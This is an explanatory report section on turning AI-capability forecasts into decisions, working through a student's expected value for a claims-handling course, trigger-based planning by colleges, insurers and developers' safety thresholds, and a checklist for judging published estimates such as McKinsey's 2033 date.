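Sarma and colleagues also rate the signals that people use to judge how soon advanced AI will arrive. They rate trends in computing power and the general shift towards earlier forecasts highly, but give low ratings to specific dates and estimates of economic effects. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, so a highly rated signal isn't necessarily an accurate guide to a particular year.

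### A training decision

Suppose a school-leaver is considering a four-year course in claims handling that starts in January 2027. The course is worth 100 if the skill stays scarce for ten years, until the end of 2036, and −40 if it doesn't, because of the fees and lost wages. Not taking the course is worth 0. If p is the probability that the skill stays scarce, the expected value of the course is

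100p − 40(1 − p) = 140p − 40

This equals zero when p is 40/140, or about 29 percent. The student should take the course if p is higher and turn it down if p is lower.

Now suppose the student finds only a forecast that AI will read claims letters as well as a top-quartile handler "between 2028 and 2050". Assume that the skill stops being scarce as soon as AI reaches that level. The student needs p, the probability that this happens after 2036, and can't get it from the range alone. If most of the probability falls around 2030, p is close to zero and the course loses money. If most of it falls around 2045, p is close to one and the course is an excellent choice.

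The range of 2028 to 2050 is the 80 percent range of the three experts' pooled forecast in the earlier example. Their full answers give the course a much lower value than the 49 it would be worth if every year in that range were equally likely, which would put the probability of a date after 2036 at 64 percent. The table's figures for 2036 are estimates from a straight line between the experts' answers for 2035 and 2040.

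| Forecast | Probability that AI has not passed by the end of 2036 | Value of the course |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 13% | −22 |
| Expert B | 31% | 4 |
| Expert C | 46% | 25 |
| Average of the three | 30% | 2 |
| Every year in the range equally likely | 64% | 49 |

The course is barely worth taking under the pooled forecast, but a student who trusts Expert A should turn it down and one who trusts Expert C should enrol.

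The delay between capability and adoption can matter as much as the choice of expert. If employers keep paying well for the skill for three years after AI passes the test, the student needs to know the probability that AI won't have passed by the end of 2033. That probability is about 44 percent in the pooled forecast, so the value of the course rises from 2 to 22.

A range can settle the decision if it has a stated probability and lies entirely on one side of the deadline. If AI has at least an 80 percent chance of reaching the level between 2040 and 2055, p is at least 80 percent and the student should enrol. If the range is instead 2028 to 2033, with the same probability, p is at most 20 percent and the student should choose something else.

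Forecasts can also influence the events they predict, as Sarma and colleagues note. If thousands of students read the same gloomy forecast and avoid the course, there will be fewer trained handlers, and insurers may pay more for them until AI can do the work.

### Acting on a date or on a measured result

A college that plans by date might decide now to close its claims course in 2032. If it plans by trigger, it ties the decision to a measured result, such as an AI system passing the claims-letter test two years in a row. A teacher who expects this in 2029 and another who expects it in 2045 can agree on the same plan. If the later forecast is right, the college won't have closed a useful course more than ten years too early.

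AI developers require stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability. In May 2025, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic applied a stricter set of safeguards to its new model Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology, and during development for models with "Critical" capability.

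Neither company had to predict when a model would reach these levels. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it, so this approach suits the risk. For policies on jobs and training, they suggest tracking job displacement, wages and productivity instead.

A trigger is useful only if someone acts on it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer commits it to pausing unilaterally when its safeguards aren't ready. Developers choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and can rewrite the rules, so outsiders have limited assurance that crossing a threshold will lead to action. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that governments will respond automatically to "trip wires", since AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without dramatic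 policy changes.

They recommend setting triggers for reassessing a plan, which requires less commitment. For example, if AI completes software projects that take several weeks or automates more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is decades away. That seems right for a national government, which can't foresee the circumstances in which it will have to act, but a college with one course and one test can reasonably commit in advance.

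### The costs of waiting for a trigger

If AI can reach the required level at any time of year, an annual test detects it six months late on average, and up to a year late. That is a long delay for software tasks, because if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Requiring two passes in a row protects the college against a lucky result but adds another year to the delay.

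Acting before the evidence is conclusive, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, reduces this delay but causes more false alarms, so some models will get expensive safeguards they didn't need. This is usually worthwhile for dangerous capabilities, since missing one threshold could do far more harm than several false alarms. It may not be worthwhile for the college, because closing a good course also harms students.

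Lead time is the harder problem. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job need years of legislative and administrative work. If a government starts only when layoffs appear, it will be too late to help the first people laid off. A government can instead build the system early and start paying for it once the trigger is met.

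Planners can also set the trigger below the level that worries them:

trigger level = target level − (yearly progress × years of notice needed)

If AI improves by 0.25 standard deviations a year and an insurer needs two years to retrain its staff, the trigger should be half a standard deviation below the target. If progress then doubles to 0.5 a year, the insurer gets only one year of notice.

The student has the same problem. Suppose that if AI has passed the test after two years, they can leave the claims course and lose 15 instead of 40. The pooled forecast gives a 10 percent chance of a pass by the end of 2028, so this option adds 2.5 to the value of the course (0.10 × 25). The gain is small because most of the risk comes later. Of the 70 percent chance that AI passes by the end of 2036, 40 percentage points fall after the student has graduated, when it is too late to leave.

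In the most extreme case, there may be almost no notice. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software improvements alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster. It recommends monitoring for early signs and having strong safeguards in place before developers automate the research.

The measure behind a trigger must also match the work. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, lists hard-to-verify tasks among AI's remaining limitations, so a college that used mathematics results as its trigger might close its negotiation course much too early. The OECD intends its capability indicators to help education ministers discuss what should happen when AI reaches the next level, for example in the social skills that teachers need. These indicators match teaching better, but the ratings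 would have to be much more recent than those of November 2024 to serve as a trigger.

Dates remain useful in a plan built on triggers. An insurer that sees a 10 percent chance of a pass within two years should start testing now and prepare a retraining plan, even if it waits for the results before deciding whether to retrain. If the chance would not reach 10 percent for 20 years, the insurer could test every few years and spend the money elsewhere.

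### A checklist for published estimates

The last column shows the checks applied to McKinsey's 2023 estimate that AI will reach median human performance in social and emotional reasoning by about 2033, a date a career adviser might well quote.

| Check | What to look for | McKinsey's date of about 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whom does "median" or "top quartile" refer to? | All workers in 2017; less clear in later wording |
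| Task | What exactly must the system do, and under what conditions? | Short general descriptions, with no test |
| Starting level | Did anyone measure current systems against people? | An expert rating of "below median" in 2017 |
| Question | What exactly did the experts have to answer? | Not published |
| Probability | How likely is the event by that date? | Not given |
| Record | How accurate were earlier dates from the same source? | The 2017 date was about 2050; AI passed the median on written tests by 2025 |
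| Last update | Which systems had the experts seen? | Those available by early 2023 |
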